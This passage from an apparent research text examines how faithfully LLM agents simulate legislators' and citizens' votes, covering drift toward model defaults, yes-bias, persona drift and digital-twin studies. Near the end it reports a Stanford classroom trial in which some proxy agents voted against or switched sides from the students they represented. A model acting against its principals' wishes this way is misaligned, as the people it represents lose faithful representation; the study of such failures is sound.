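For the four members, a = −0.1 and b = 0.2, so λ is 0.8 and the point of attraction is −0.1 / 0.8 = −0.125. Members on either side move toward this point, and a member already there would stay in place. If the model's ideal point is also about −0.125 when it represents nobody, the errors fit drift toward the default. If its measured default is −0.6, something else is moving the members closer together.

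Every line with a slope other than 1 has such a point, so the calculation means little without a measured default to compare it with. The estimate is also unreliable when the slope is close to 1. With an intercept of −0.02, a slope of 0.95 puts the point at −0.4 and a slope of 0.98 puts it at −1. A tester can re-estimate the line many times with randomly chosen members to see how far the point moves.

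The point of attraction can also match the model's default position by coincidence. In the six-member chamber where a simulation gave everybody their party's average position, the line had a slope of 0.86 and a shift of 0, so its point of attraction is 0, as it would be if the model drifted toward a centrist default. But when each party is fitted separately, the Democrats gather at −0.4 and the Republicans at 0.4, whereas drift would draw both parties toward the same point.

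More convincing evidence would come from having several models with different defaults simulate the same members from the same records. If the defaults cause the errors, each model's errors should lean toward its own default.

### Errors that look like drift

Random answers also pull members toward the centre. This happened when some of an agent's answers depended only on which option the prompt listed first. Asking every question in both orders reveals these answers because they flip, and leaving them out returns members to their real positions. Errors caused by the model's default would remain, because the model gives the same answer in either order. Some answers also flip because the vote is close, so the tester should report the results with and without the flipped answers.

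An agent that tends to vote yes can shift members' estimated positions in either direction, depending on the agenda. Balancing conservative and liberal bills removes this shift, but the tendency then looks like compression, with estimates pulled toward the center. Suppose 50 conservative bills have β = 2, 50 liberal bills have β = −2, and every cut-point is 0. A member at 1 supports 88 percent of the conservative bills and 12 percent of the liberal ones. An agent that turns half of the member's nays into yeas supports 94 percent and 56 percent, respectively, so its fitted position is 0.40 instead of 1.

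The tester can detect the habit by measuring support for conservative and liberal bills separately. In this example both rates rise, whereas drift to the left would raise support for liberal bills and lower it for conservative ones. Barmettler used this check on two models that usually voted no. Grok 4.20 rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, and Mistral Large rejected 78 and 88 percent. Both models seem to vote against change in general rather than against one side's policies.

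A model's habit of voting yes can affect which country it appears to agree with. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to vote on 5,555 United Nations General Assembly resolutions and told them not to represent any country. GPT-5 supported 97.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.5 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.8 percent and DeepSeek 37.8 percent. In votes since 2001, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude agreed more often with China than with any other permanent member of the Security Council. China also supports most resolutions, which raises its agreement with any model that usually votes yes.

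Chupilkin therefore estimated ideal points, which give more weight to resolutions that divide countries. The same three models were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek was closest to France. The United States was the country furthest from all four. But the models' positions still followed the order of their yes rates, with GPT-5 furthest from the United States and DeepSeek nearest. The Assembly had adopted all of these resolutions, often over American opposition, so a tendency to vote yes could produce the same order without any particular view of world politics.

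Another check is to ask separately whether the House should pass a bill and whether the House should reject it. The wording has to be plain. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against questions that begin "don't you agree", because a yes to them is ambiguous.

Party stereotyping can also look like drift if a tester checks only one party. An agent that stereotypes might make every Democrat too liberal, as drift toward a liberal default could. But it would also make Republicans too conservative, whereas drift would move them left, so testing both parties distinguishes the two. Across the whole chamber, stereotyping can push the slope b above 1, in which case the formula for the point of attraction gives a point that members move away from. With a = 0.05 and b = 1.5, that point is −0.1, and members at 0.4 and −0.4 move to 0.65 and −0.55.

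*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asked models to place the parties on issue scales. The models put the parties further apart than human respondents did, and careful prompts only partly corrected this. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) used LLM agents to simulate people who discussed the 2024 presidential election on the social network X. The agents caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

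Stereotyping and drift can cancel out. If a stereotype moves a Republican 0.2 to the right and drift moves the same member 0.2 to the left, the simulated position will match the real one. The tester can still detect drift in the individual votes, because it should cause more errors on bills where the member's real vote differs from the model's default vote. Those bills may also be harder to predict for other reasons, so the tester should compare two models whose default votes differ on the same bills.

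### 710 members of the European Parliament

Kreutner and colleagues measured the models' default position and also simulated 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 important votes from 2024, a total of 27,770 individual choices. Their paper appeared in March 2026 but used models from 2024, a large and a small version each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The large Llama model did best, with a weighted F1 of 0.793, when it received a list of each member's attributes and reasoned before voting. Always predicting a vote in favour scored 0.666.

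The model did best on the centre-left, liberal and Green groups and worst on the groups at both ends. (In EuroParlVote, the Greens were the hardest group for GPT-4o.) The model also predicted almost no abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues point out that most real abstentions came from groups usually in opposition, which are freer to abstain because they don't have to hold a majority together. A simulated member doesn't have to consider whether a majority depends on its vote.

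When voting without a persona, the two large models each backed 43 of the 47 proposals. The small Llama model backed 46, while the small Qwen model backed 39, abstained on five and opposed three. The Llama models and the large Qwen model agreed most with the Socialists and the liberal Renew group, which Kreutner and colleagues take as further evidence of a centre-left bias. But a model that supports nearly everything will agree most with the groups that support most proposals, whatever their politics. A tendency to vote yes would also explain the poor results for groups at both ends of the political spectrum, which oppose more proposals.

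The prompts may have encouraged this tendency. They described each proposal through speeches by the groups' representatives, and the large Llama model classified about two-thirds of those speeches as favourable. Kreutner and colleagues therefore had the same model rewrite every speech to argue the opposite side, using only information from the original. Three people checked one rewritten speech for each proposal and judged that 43 of the 47 did argue the opposite side.

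With the reversed speeches, the large Llama model's default support fell from 43 of the 47 proposals to 32, and the small one's fell from 46 to 38. The large model still supported most of the proposals, even though most of the speeches argued against them. Neither Qwen model changed its votes.

Kreutner and colleagues then had the large Llama model play the members using the reversed speeches, this time without reasoning first. Its weighted F1 fell from 0.772 to 0.753. Simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups voted against proposals much more often than before, while those in the centre hardly changed. Kreutner and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty maintaining views that differ from its default.

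The centrists might also have changed fewer votes because they were almost certain to vote yes before the speeches. On the logistic curve, the same shift that lowers a 95 percent chance of voting yes to 87 percent lowers a 60 percent chance to 36 percent. The speeches could therefore have affected both groups equally and still changed far more votes at the ends of the scale. Measuring the model's probability of voting yes, rather than recording single votes, would show which explanation is right.

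### Long conversations and debates

So far, each simulated vote has come directly after a description of the member. A proxy that talks with its owner for weeks, or bargains with other proxies, must also stay faithful as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a possible cause of drift, in which the original instruction has less and less influence compared with everything that follows it.

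Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds of conversation and gave them personality tests at regular intervals. Over time, the scores moved away from the character's and toward those the same model got without a character. They drifted more when the user set practical tasks, such as planning a trip, than when the user asked about the character's life. The conversations were well within the length the models could process, so the drift didn't happen simply because the models had lost the beginning. The study measured personality rather than political positions, but the same design would work with Marsh and her bills.

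The default can also shift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked Qwen 3 32B's internal activity and found that the model stayed close to its usual assistant character when helping with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness. The tester should therefore measure Marsh's simulated votes and the default at the same point in the same kind of conversation. A reminder may also help. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found that a single reminder largely restored the intended manner. A political proxy could reread its owner's record before every vote, or start a new conversation each time.

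Debates add pressure from other agents. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had small or older models, such as Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini, play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American in ten-round debates about abortion, climate change, guns and illegal immigration. Another model scored each speaker's attitude. The Republican agents moved toward the Democratic agents, who hardly moved, and the neutral agents were closer to the Democrats throughout. But agents from the same party sometimes made one another more extreme, which a simple pull toward a default doesn't explain.

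Without a comparison in which nobody debates, it is hard to tell whether the other agents caused these shifts. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, November 2026) includes such a comparison. Ten agents with firm views for or against electric-car subsidies answered the same six questions in each of 20 rounds. Three of the questions favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything would score zero.

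In the five models tested without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, only 60 percent of the Claude Opus 5 agents did. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents also moved much closer together, while GPT-4.1's and Gemini 3.7 Flash's agents stayed in two separate camps. Newer models are therefore not necessarily steadier. Comparing runs with and without discussion mattered even more for a panel with a broader mix of views, where Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as much when they only answered the questions repeatedly as when they debated.

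Agents may converge by compromising with one another rather than by drifting toward the model's default, so a tester also has to check where they end up. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority view after a discussion with the answer the same model gave when asked directly, and the two usually matched. If agents only average one another's opinions, the group must stay within its starting range. Agents that begin between 0.2 and 0.6, for example, can't end at 0.8. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that in some model families the group did leave its starting range, so something other than the participants' opinions must have influenced it.

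Drift toward the model's default position would be a serious problem for a legislature of debating proxies like the one Schneier and Sanders imagine. If all the proxies run on the same model, their agreement may reflect that default more than any compromise between the people they represent.

### What can reduce the drift

Giving the agent more information about the person, so that it has less to fill in from its default, has had mixed results. When run without reasoning, both of Kreutner and colleagues' small models did better with a summary of the member's Wikipedia page than with a short list of attributes, but the large models did slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 details of Swiss politicians' committees and affiliations barely reduced its error. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* warns that richer profiles may even produce stronger caricatures. Voting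 records are more promising than biographies because they contain a member's actual dissents. A tester can check whether they help by adding more votes to the prompt and seeing whether λ falls.

Fine-tuning can change the model's default position. The assistant training that Aldahoul and colleagues studied moved models by 1 to 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about 4. Further training on Marsh's votes could presumably move a model toward her positions. But she votes with her party 90 percent of the time, so the model might mainly learn to predict the Republican party line. Earlier experiments with fine-tuning for ideological positions blurred neighbouring positions in this way. The tester would also have to measure the default again after fine-tuning.

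Having the model reason before it votes is cheaper. It helped three of the four models in the European Parliament study, here given only the list of attributes:

| Model | Weighted F1, voting at once | Weighted F1, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.687 | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.688 | 0.670 |

Kreutner and colleagues report that reasoning helped most with members whose votes differed from the model's default. Debevc and colleagues found that reasoning first also changes a model's own position on the Political Compass, so the improvement could come partly from the default moving closer to those members, rather than from the default having less influence.

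A tester can also leave the simulation alone and correct the estimated position afterwards, by running the fitted line backwards:

corrected = (simulated − a) / b

The correction moves the member simulated at 0.06 back to (0.06 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.8. The tester has to estimate a and b from other members, because this member's real position is what the correction is meant to recover. With a slope of 0.2, the correction also multiplies chance errors by five, so a standard error of 0.06 becomes 0.3, almost the whole distance between a moderate and a typical member of the same party in the six-member chamber. If the simulation gave every member of a party the same position, no formula can restore the differences between them.

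Correcting a proxy's position does not also correct its votes. Turning a corrected position into a vote requires the bill's parameters, β and α, which the proxy doesn't yet have for a new bill. Improving the simulation therefore helps more than improving the correction.

Subtracting a model's default position doesn't correct errors that have no consistent direction. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the official justifications for 15 Romanian bills. The models did well on routine bills, such as those adopting European Union rules, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. Lucau and Voicu argue that ignorance of local circumstances is a greater danger to legislators than a stable political bias. They didn't measure the models' political positions, so their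 experiment can't show which danger is greater. But a proxy that gets a bill's purpose wrong can vote against the wishes of the person it represents, and the error can go in either political direction.

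## Predicting the choices of ordinary citizens

Ruth Keller, an imaginary voter in Ellen Marsh's district, has never cast a roll-call vote, and her ballots are secret. An agent that votes for her may have only a short description, ten survey answers or an interview transcript. The model can't have learned her opinions in training, as it might have learned a senator's. Memorized opinions therefore can't affect the test results, but the model has to infer more of her views.

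Keller has no party leaders pressing her and no votes to trade, so her choices depend more directly on her own views than Marsh's do. But her views may be less settled. If she answers the same survey question twice, her answers may differ, and no agent can match both.

### A person's own consistency

Test-retest consistency is the share of questions that a person answers the same way when asked again. If Keller repeats only 80 percent of her answers after two weeks, an agent that matches 70 percent of her original answers is only 10 percentage points below Keller herself. Researchers therefore often divide the agent's accuracy by the person's consistency, which gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 here.

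A person's consistency is a reasonable ceiling for an agent's accuracy, but an agent can exceed it. Suppose that on every yes-or-no question Keller has a 90 percent chance of giving one particular answer. Her answers on two occasions will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agent that always gives her more likely answer will be right 90 percent of the time, because its predictions don't vary by chance as her second answers do. People may also remember what they said the first time, which raises their consistency, or change their minds, which lowers it. Consistency is still a useful measure because it shows how much disagreement to expect between two sets of answers from the same person.

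In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of agents built from interviews with how consistently people repeat their own answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's whole transcript and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes. The agents matched 68.85 percent of the participants' answers. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched 81.25 percent of their own earlier answers, so the agents were 85 percent as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and ideology scored 71 percent on the same measure.

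In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. The new results include a very simple baseline, which gives everybody the most common answer to each question. In this table, the last column shows how far each method gets from that baseline toward the participants' own consistency:

| Method | Answers matched | Share of the ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
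|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3 percent | 75 percent | 0 |
| Claude, demographics only | 60.4 percent | 76 percent | 5 percent |
| Claude, other survey answers | 69.3 percent | 87 percent | 50 percent |
| Claude, interview | 69.4 percent | 87 percent | 50 percent |
| Claude, interview and survey | 72.8 percent | 92 percent | 67 percent |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | 75.2 percent | 95 percent | 79 percent |
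| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

A method that uses no information about the individual already reaches 75 percent of the ceiling, so the well-known 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Adding demographics barely improves on that baseline. Interviews and surveys improve on it a lot, and fine-tuning adds more, though the Qwen model had the advantage of being trained on participants' responses from the same study.

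The interviews help partly because the model can look up some answers in them. The transcripts state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Length matters less, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript. Keller might therefore not need to talk for two hours.

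Participants also played five economic games, in which they made choices such as how much money to share. None of the prompted agents, including those given interviews or surveys, predicted these choices better than the average choice did. People's accounts of themselves may therefore be a better guide to their opinions than to what they do when money is involved.

### When more personal data helps

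Other researchers have found much smaller gains from personal data. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people who had each answered more than 500 questions for a public dataset, Twin-2K-500. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to political donations. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in each person's place, with all of that person's Twin-2K-500 answers in the prompt.

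The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the person's real answer, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin's answer is 6, the twin is off by one-sixth and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. They averaged 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when given no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers therefore barely improved accuracy.

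The full records helped the twins tell people apart. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with only demographics and 0.08 with no information about the person, though it was lower on political questions. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise without the answers becoming more accurate. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate something 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by 1, but only the twins with the full record put the two people in the right order.

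The two research teams' results may differ because one team's questions resembled its data more closely. A person's other survey answers are a good guide to their opinions on the General Social Survey, whereas personality tests and pricing questions may be little help in predicting their responses in a new study of hiring algorithms. The newer model may also be better at using a long record, although none of the other models Peng and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did clearly better than GPT-4.1. For Keller, ten past choices on ballot measures would probably be more useful than hundreds of answers about her personality.

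How the prompt organises the data matters too. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which also used Twin-2K-500, concludes that the hard part is working out which earlier answers bear on a question and in which direction. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorted each person's answers into profiles of their background, ways of making decisions, and preferences. Models predicted new answers modestly better from these three profiles than from the raw transcript. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compared political groups rather than individuals, and found that a free-text description of each person helped some models and hurt others.

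Even when a language model is given a detailed profile of a person, its answers can match the typical answers for that profile more closely than the person's own. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of 14,000 people in 28 European countries, built from survey responses that included their country and personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. Their answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT) with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's actual answer.

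The profiles limited how high the second pair of figures could go. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so even a perfect estimate of the typical answer would have scored no higher. The models fell short of that and also exaggerated how much a profile determines a person's answers. Profiles accounted for 19 percent of the variation in real answers, and they produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers. Asking the models again didn't recover the differences between people with the same profile, because the repeated answers varied far less than those people's answers do.

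A model's tendency to give its default answers instead of the person's also depends on the data it has about them. GPT-4.1's twins answered more like the same model with no personal information than like the people they represented. They were also more willing than those people to pay taxes for universal health care. Park and colleagues found the same tendency in Claude when it had only demographics, since it agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the person 61 percent. With interviews and surveys, it agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent. Both versions had at most a tiny partisan lean on the 92 questions most related to ideology. But the agents' opinions followed their ideology too closely. The average correlation between ideology and opinions was 0.26 for participants, 0.38 for the best-informed agents, and 0.57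 for agents with only demographics.

Pollsters have had similar trouble with simulated samples. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments at Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the answer. In one, giving GPT-5 each respondent's voting history and opinion on tariffs improved its predictions of congressional vote but worsened its predictions of approval of President Trump. The most elaborate system used GPT-5.4 and 1,000 artificial citizens built from census records and survey data. Its estimates were off by 1.8 points on congressional vote and 2.1 on Trump approval, about as much as two real polls might differ by chance, but they were off by 11 points on the federal budget.

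Some errors also cancelled out in the national figures. Averaged over 16 questions, the estimates were off by 6.6 points for the whole sample, but by 11.7 among Republicans and 13.8 among Democrats, because the system's estimates for both parties were too close to an even split. Increasing the number of artificial citizens from 500 to 5,000 made almost no difference. Adding current news made most answers worse, because the artificial citizens treated national opinion as an instruction for how to answer. Having the model reason about each citizen first helped most, reducing the average error from about 8 points to 6.7.

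### Policy choices in Brazil's 2022 election

Predicting a population's preferences is a different task from predicting one person's, such as Keller's. Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo tested both in an experiment published in 2024 and reprinted in the 2026 thesis. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website called Brazucracia saw two policy proposals at a time and chose the one they preferred. The 67 proposals came mostly from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and formed 2,211 possible pairs. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, about 33 each.

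The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B on the choices of half the participants, then predicted the choices of the other half. The prompts gave each person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, but none of their own choices. Llama 2 7B did best, with 76.7 percent correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 70.4 percent, Mistral 7B 69.4 percent and Falcon 7B 69.3 percent. All six models are now several generations old. BERT, an even older model included for comparison, got 50.8 percent, no better than guessing.

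They compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The rule resembles the party-line baseline for legislators. They compared each model with the rule in four cases, based on the participant's side and whose proposal the participant chose, and the models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose Lula's proposals, for example, every model was right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the rule.

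The 71 percent is puzzling because a rule that always predicts Lula's proposals for people on the left can't be wrong when they chose one of his proposals over one from outside his programme. The figure must therefore come from a different way of counting cases than the thesis describes, which makes the 21 victories hard to interpret.

When both proposals came from the same candidate, the bundle rule couldn't make a prediction, but the models were right 65 to 77 percent of the time. Gudiño-Rosero takes this as a sign that they captured more than a left-right divide. But the models had trained on the other participants' choices, so they may only have learned which proposals were popular. The Brazilian study has no popularity baseline like the one that beat the language models in Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's Chilean data. Because the prompts contained only a description of each participant, the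 models would also have made the same predictions for two participants with the same description, even if their choices differed.

All six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. These gaps remained when the researchers balanced the group sizes before training, so the volunteers' leftward lean doesn't fully explain them. For most of the models, including Llama 2, swapping the order of the two proposals changed the answer in more than 30 percent of pairs.

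For the aggregate test, the researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won:

win rate = times chosen / times shown

They then compared the win rates in a small sample with those among all 267 participants. A random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 0.30, where 1 is a perfect linear match. They fine-tuned a model on those 13 people's choices and used it to predict the choices of about 50 others from their descriptions. Adding these predictions to the sample raised R² to about 0.75. With a 25 percent sample, the predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 points.

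Individual errors matter less here because many cancel in the total. But R², like a correlation, doesn't measure compression. In one version of the experiment, GPT-3.5 also received some of the participants' own choices, which improved the collective ranking further. That version would be more relevant to a proxy if the researchers had scored it person by person.

The thesis reports a "test-retest" reliability of 95.38 percent, but nobody answered the same questions twice. The researchers compared the rankings from separate groups of participants and extrapolated to the full sample. The win rates from two groups of 53 people had an R² of 0.72, and larger groups agreed more closely. A collective ranking can be very stable even if many participants would change their answers the next day, so the reliability figure isn't a ceiling for individual predictions.

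### Thirty students and ten shareholder proposals

In *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), Andrew Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew describe how Hall's class at Stanford tested whether AI agents would vote like the students who had trained them. About thirty students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing what the survey was for. A week later, each student taught an agent their views in conversation. The system stored the student's answers in a file and added them to the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which then voted on the same ten proposals.

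The agents agreed with their students on 62 percent of the votes on average, and two agents got all ten right. Hall and colleagues put the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had guessed at random. With thirty agents, the odds are closer to 1 in 2,450.

The average agent did better than a coin, so the perfect scores should be compared with what agents of average accuracy would produce. An agent with a 62 percent chance of getting each vote right has a 0.62¹⁰, or 0.84 percent, chance of a perfect score. Among thirty such agents, the probability of two or more perfect scores is about 3 percent. This is some evidence that the agents differed in accuracy. If half of them had an accuracy of 50 percent and half 74 percent, the average would still be 62 percent, but the probability would rise to 17 percent.

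Even if they did differ, the interviews may not be the reason, because some students are easier to predict than others. One sentence might be enough for an agent to perfectly predict a student who supports every environmental and social proposal, while no interview would help much with a student who decides case by case.

The test also lacks two simple baselines, an agent that always votes yes and one that always votes no. One of them would beat the average agent whenever the students' votes split more unevenly than 62 to 38. For example, if the students supported 65 percent of the proposals, always voting yes would score 65 percent. The students also didn't vote on the proposals a second time, so there is no measure of their own consistency to serve as a ceiling for the agents' accuracy. Hall and colleagues admit that on many issues they weren't sure what they thought, and that Claude sometimes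 seemed to do the thinking for them. If the conversation changed a student's mind, an agent could have represented the new opinion correctly and still failed the test.

The students' interview methods are the most original part of the experiment. Two students had perfect agents. One began with a paragraph about the issues she cared about and answered about twenty questions. The questions kept returning to what her paragraph had covered, so she asked for ten that the agent expected her to find hard. It then asked about gun control and health care, where it had no information about her views yet. The other student answered only a few questions, then had Claude challenge his answers and summarise what it had learned from his replies.

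A third student answered five questions at length, explaining what evidence mattered to him and how far each rule extended. A fourth let the agent choose the questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects they hadn't discussed. The agent replied that he wanted companies to be transparent but not restricted, a principle he had never stated but agreed with. A fifth had Claude read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" from them, although people also read writers they disagree with.

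Citizens have limited patience for questions, so it is sensible for the agent to ask about what it doesn't know, much as researchers might choose informative votes for legislators. But two successes aren't enough to show that this works better than the alternatives. A fair comparison would assign students to methods at random. It would need about 340 votes for each method, or 34 students with ten proposals each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 62 to 72 percent. It would need more if some students are much easier to predict than others.

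### Citizens on legislators' scales

A tester may also want to know whether Keller is closer to Marsh or to Marsh's Democratic opponent, which requires putting all three on the same scale.

If citizens and legislators answer entirely different questions, their positions can't be compared, because an analyst can shift one group's scale without changing the other's. Bafumi and Herron solved this problem in 2010 by asking survey respondents how they would vote on bills that Congress had already voted on. The shared bills put both groups on the same scale, provided that each bill has the same β and α for both groups. Stephen Jessee, who had used a similar method in 2009, described such respondents as "guest senators" who stop by to vote on a few bills.

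The assumption can fail in two ways. Suppose a bill has β = 6 and α = 3 among legislators, so its cut-point is 0.5. The survey's summary doesn't mention the bill's cost, which makes citizens more willing to support it and moves their cut-point to 0. Keller's real position is 0.3, so her value in the formula is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. An analyst who uses the legislators' parameters would solve 6x − 3 = 1.8 and get x = 0.8. If all the bills are like this one, Keller will seem to agree exactly with Marsh, although she is well to Marsh's left.

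Citizens may also answer less predictably than legislators because they know less about the bills. If the cut-point is 0.5 for both groups but β is 6 among legislators and only 2 among citizens, a citizen at 2 has a value of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The method uses the legislators' β, so it solves 6x − 3 = 3 and places this citizen at 1. It would therefore make citizens on both sides of the cut-point look more moderate than they are.

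Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, used two datasets from earlier studies to test the assumption that a bill's parameters are the same for legislators and citizens. A model with separate parameters for each group fitted so much better that they could reject the shared-parameter model with great confidence. Forcing the parameters to be equal worsened the fit by more than moving one whole group a long way along the scale did. An analyst who accepts shared parameters despite the worse fit therefore has no grounds for ruling out such a shift, and can't say how close citizens are to their legislators. Lewis and Tausanovitch suggest that the parameters differ because legislators have trained staff and know what a bill does for each district, while survey respondents make quick judgments from a short description.

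Jessee became more cautious too. In *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, he agrees that the standard method can go wrong but proposes a model for checking how much the results depend on its assumptions. The model also lets analysts control what the shared scale measures, for example by basing it on one group's votes. The two positions have similar practical implications. A tester can use shared bills to estimate roughly where citizens stand, but shouldn't report that Keller is 0.1 to the left of Marsh.

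A fidelity test doesn't require the legislators' scale. Keller and her simulation answer the same questions, so the tester can estimate the questions' parameters from other citizens' answers and use them to place both. Precision is a bigger problem. Ten questions with β = 2 and cut-points exactly at Keller's position would give a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for Marsh's 100 bills. That error is larger than the 0.2 gap between neighbours in the same party in the six-member chamber.

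A tester can average out much of this uncertainty over many citizens. With 1,000 of them, chance variation in the answers would shift the average gap between real and simulated positions by only about 0.01, so a general drift to the left would be easy to see. Compression is harder to measure because noise in the real positions flattens the fitted line. If citizens' true positions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and ten answers measure them with an error of 0.32, even a perfect simulation would have a slope of about 0.71 instead of 1. To account for this, the tester can ask the citizens the same ten questions again and compare the simulation's slope with the slope from their first positions to their second, which noise would flatten by the same amount.

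## When the proxy acts: advice, bargaining and manipulation

An agent that correctly predicted all of Ruth Keller's votes could still serve her badly when advising her or bargaining for her. An ideal point shows which side she is likely to take, but not how much she cares about the result, what she would give up to get it, or when she would want the agent to ask her first.

### The same position with opposite priorities

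Keller and her neighbour, Paul Osei, have the same ideal point. Both want a new library, and both oppose a road toll. Keller values the library at 5 and the defeat of the toll at 1, while Osei values them at 1 and 5. Another agent offers each of them its vote for the library in return for a vote for the toll. If both measures pass with the trade and fail without it, Keller gains 5 and loses 1, so she should accept. Osei gains 1 and loses 5, so he should refuse. A proxy given only their ideal point has to give the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them.

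The spatial formula can't represent differences in how strongly voters care about a bill. In P(yea) = F(βx − α), β describes how sharply a bill divides the chamber and is the same for every voter. Someone who would march for the library and someone who mildly prefers it can have the same probability of voting yea.

Priorities also determine when an agent should consult its owner. Suppose the agent is 85 percent sure how each neighbour would vote on the library and 60 percent sure about the toll, and that a wrong vote loses them whatever the result is worth to them. On the library, the expected loss is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 for Keller and 0.15 for Osei. On the toll, it is 0.4 for Keller and 2 for Osei. If an interruption is as bad for each of them as a loss of 0.5, the agent should ask Keller about the library and Osei about the toll. An agent that asked about the vote it was least sure of would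 ask both about the toll.

A tester could measure this kind of knowledge in much the same way as knowledge of votes. The owner would accept or reject each trade on a list, and the agent would see some of the answers and predict the rest. Almost all tests of fidelity so far have used votes or survey answers instead.

### The Stanford legislature

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how Andrew Hall's class at Stanford let its agents bargain in 2026. A week earlier, the agents had matched their students on 62 percent of votes. Each agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and received 100 tokens. The agents voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. They could make public statements and offer one another tokens for votes. The software enforced any deal an agent accepted, whatever the agent wrote afterwards. The students could watch but not intervene.

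One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student said he would have wanted this. Another agent voted against its student on all three proposals and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Many agents spent tokens on votes that were already going their way.

This was a classroom demonstration without controls, and chance could explain several of these events. An agent that is right 62 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance (0.38³) of getting three votes in a row wrong. Among thirty such agents, the chance that at least one does so is 82 percent, even without any bargaining. An agent that sold its vote on one of the three proposals at random would choose the least important one a third of the time. Hall and his co-authors concede that the successful trade may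 have been a fluke.

The wasted payments are harder to attribute to chance because they were widespread. If 14 of 30 agents support a proposal and it needs 16 votes, the supporters should pay two opponents to switch. Paying an existing supporter can make sense if a rival might otherwise buy that vote later, because the software made deals binding. But several students noticed that the payments didn't seem to follow this reasoning.

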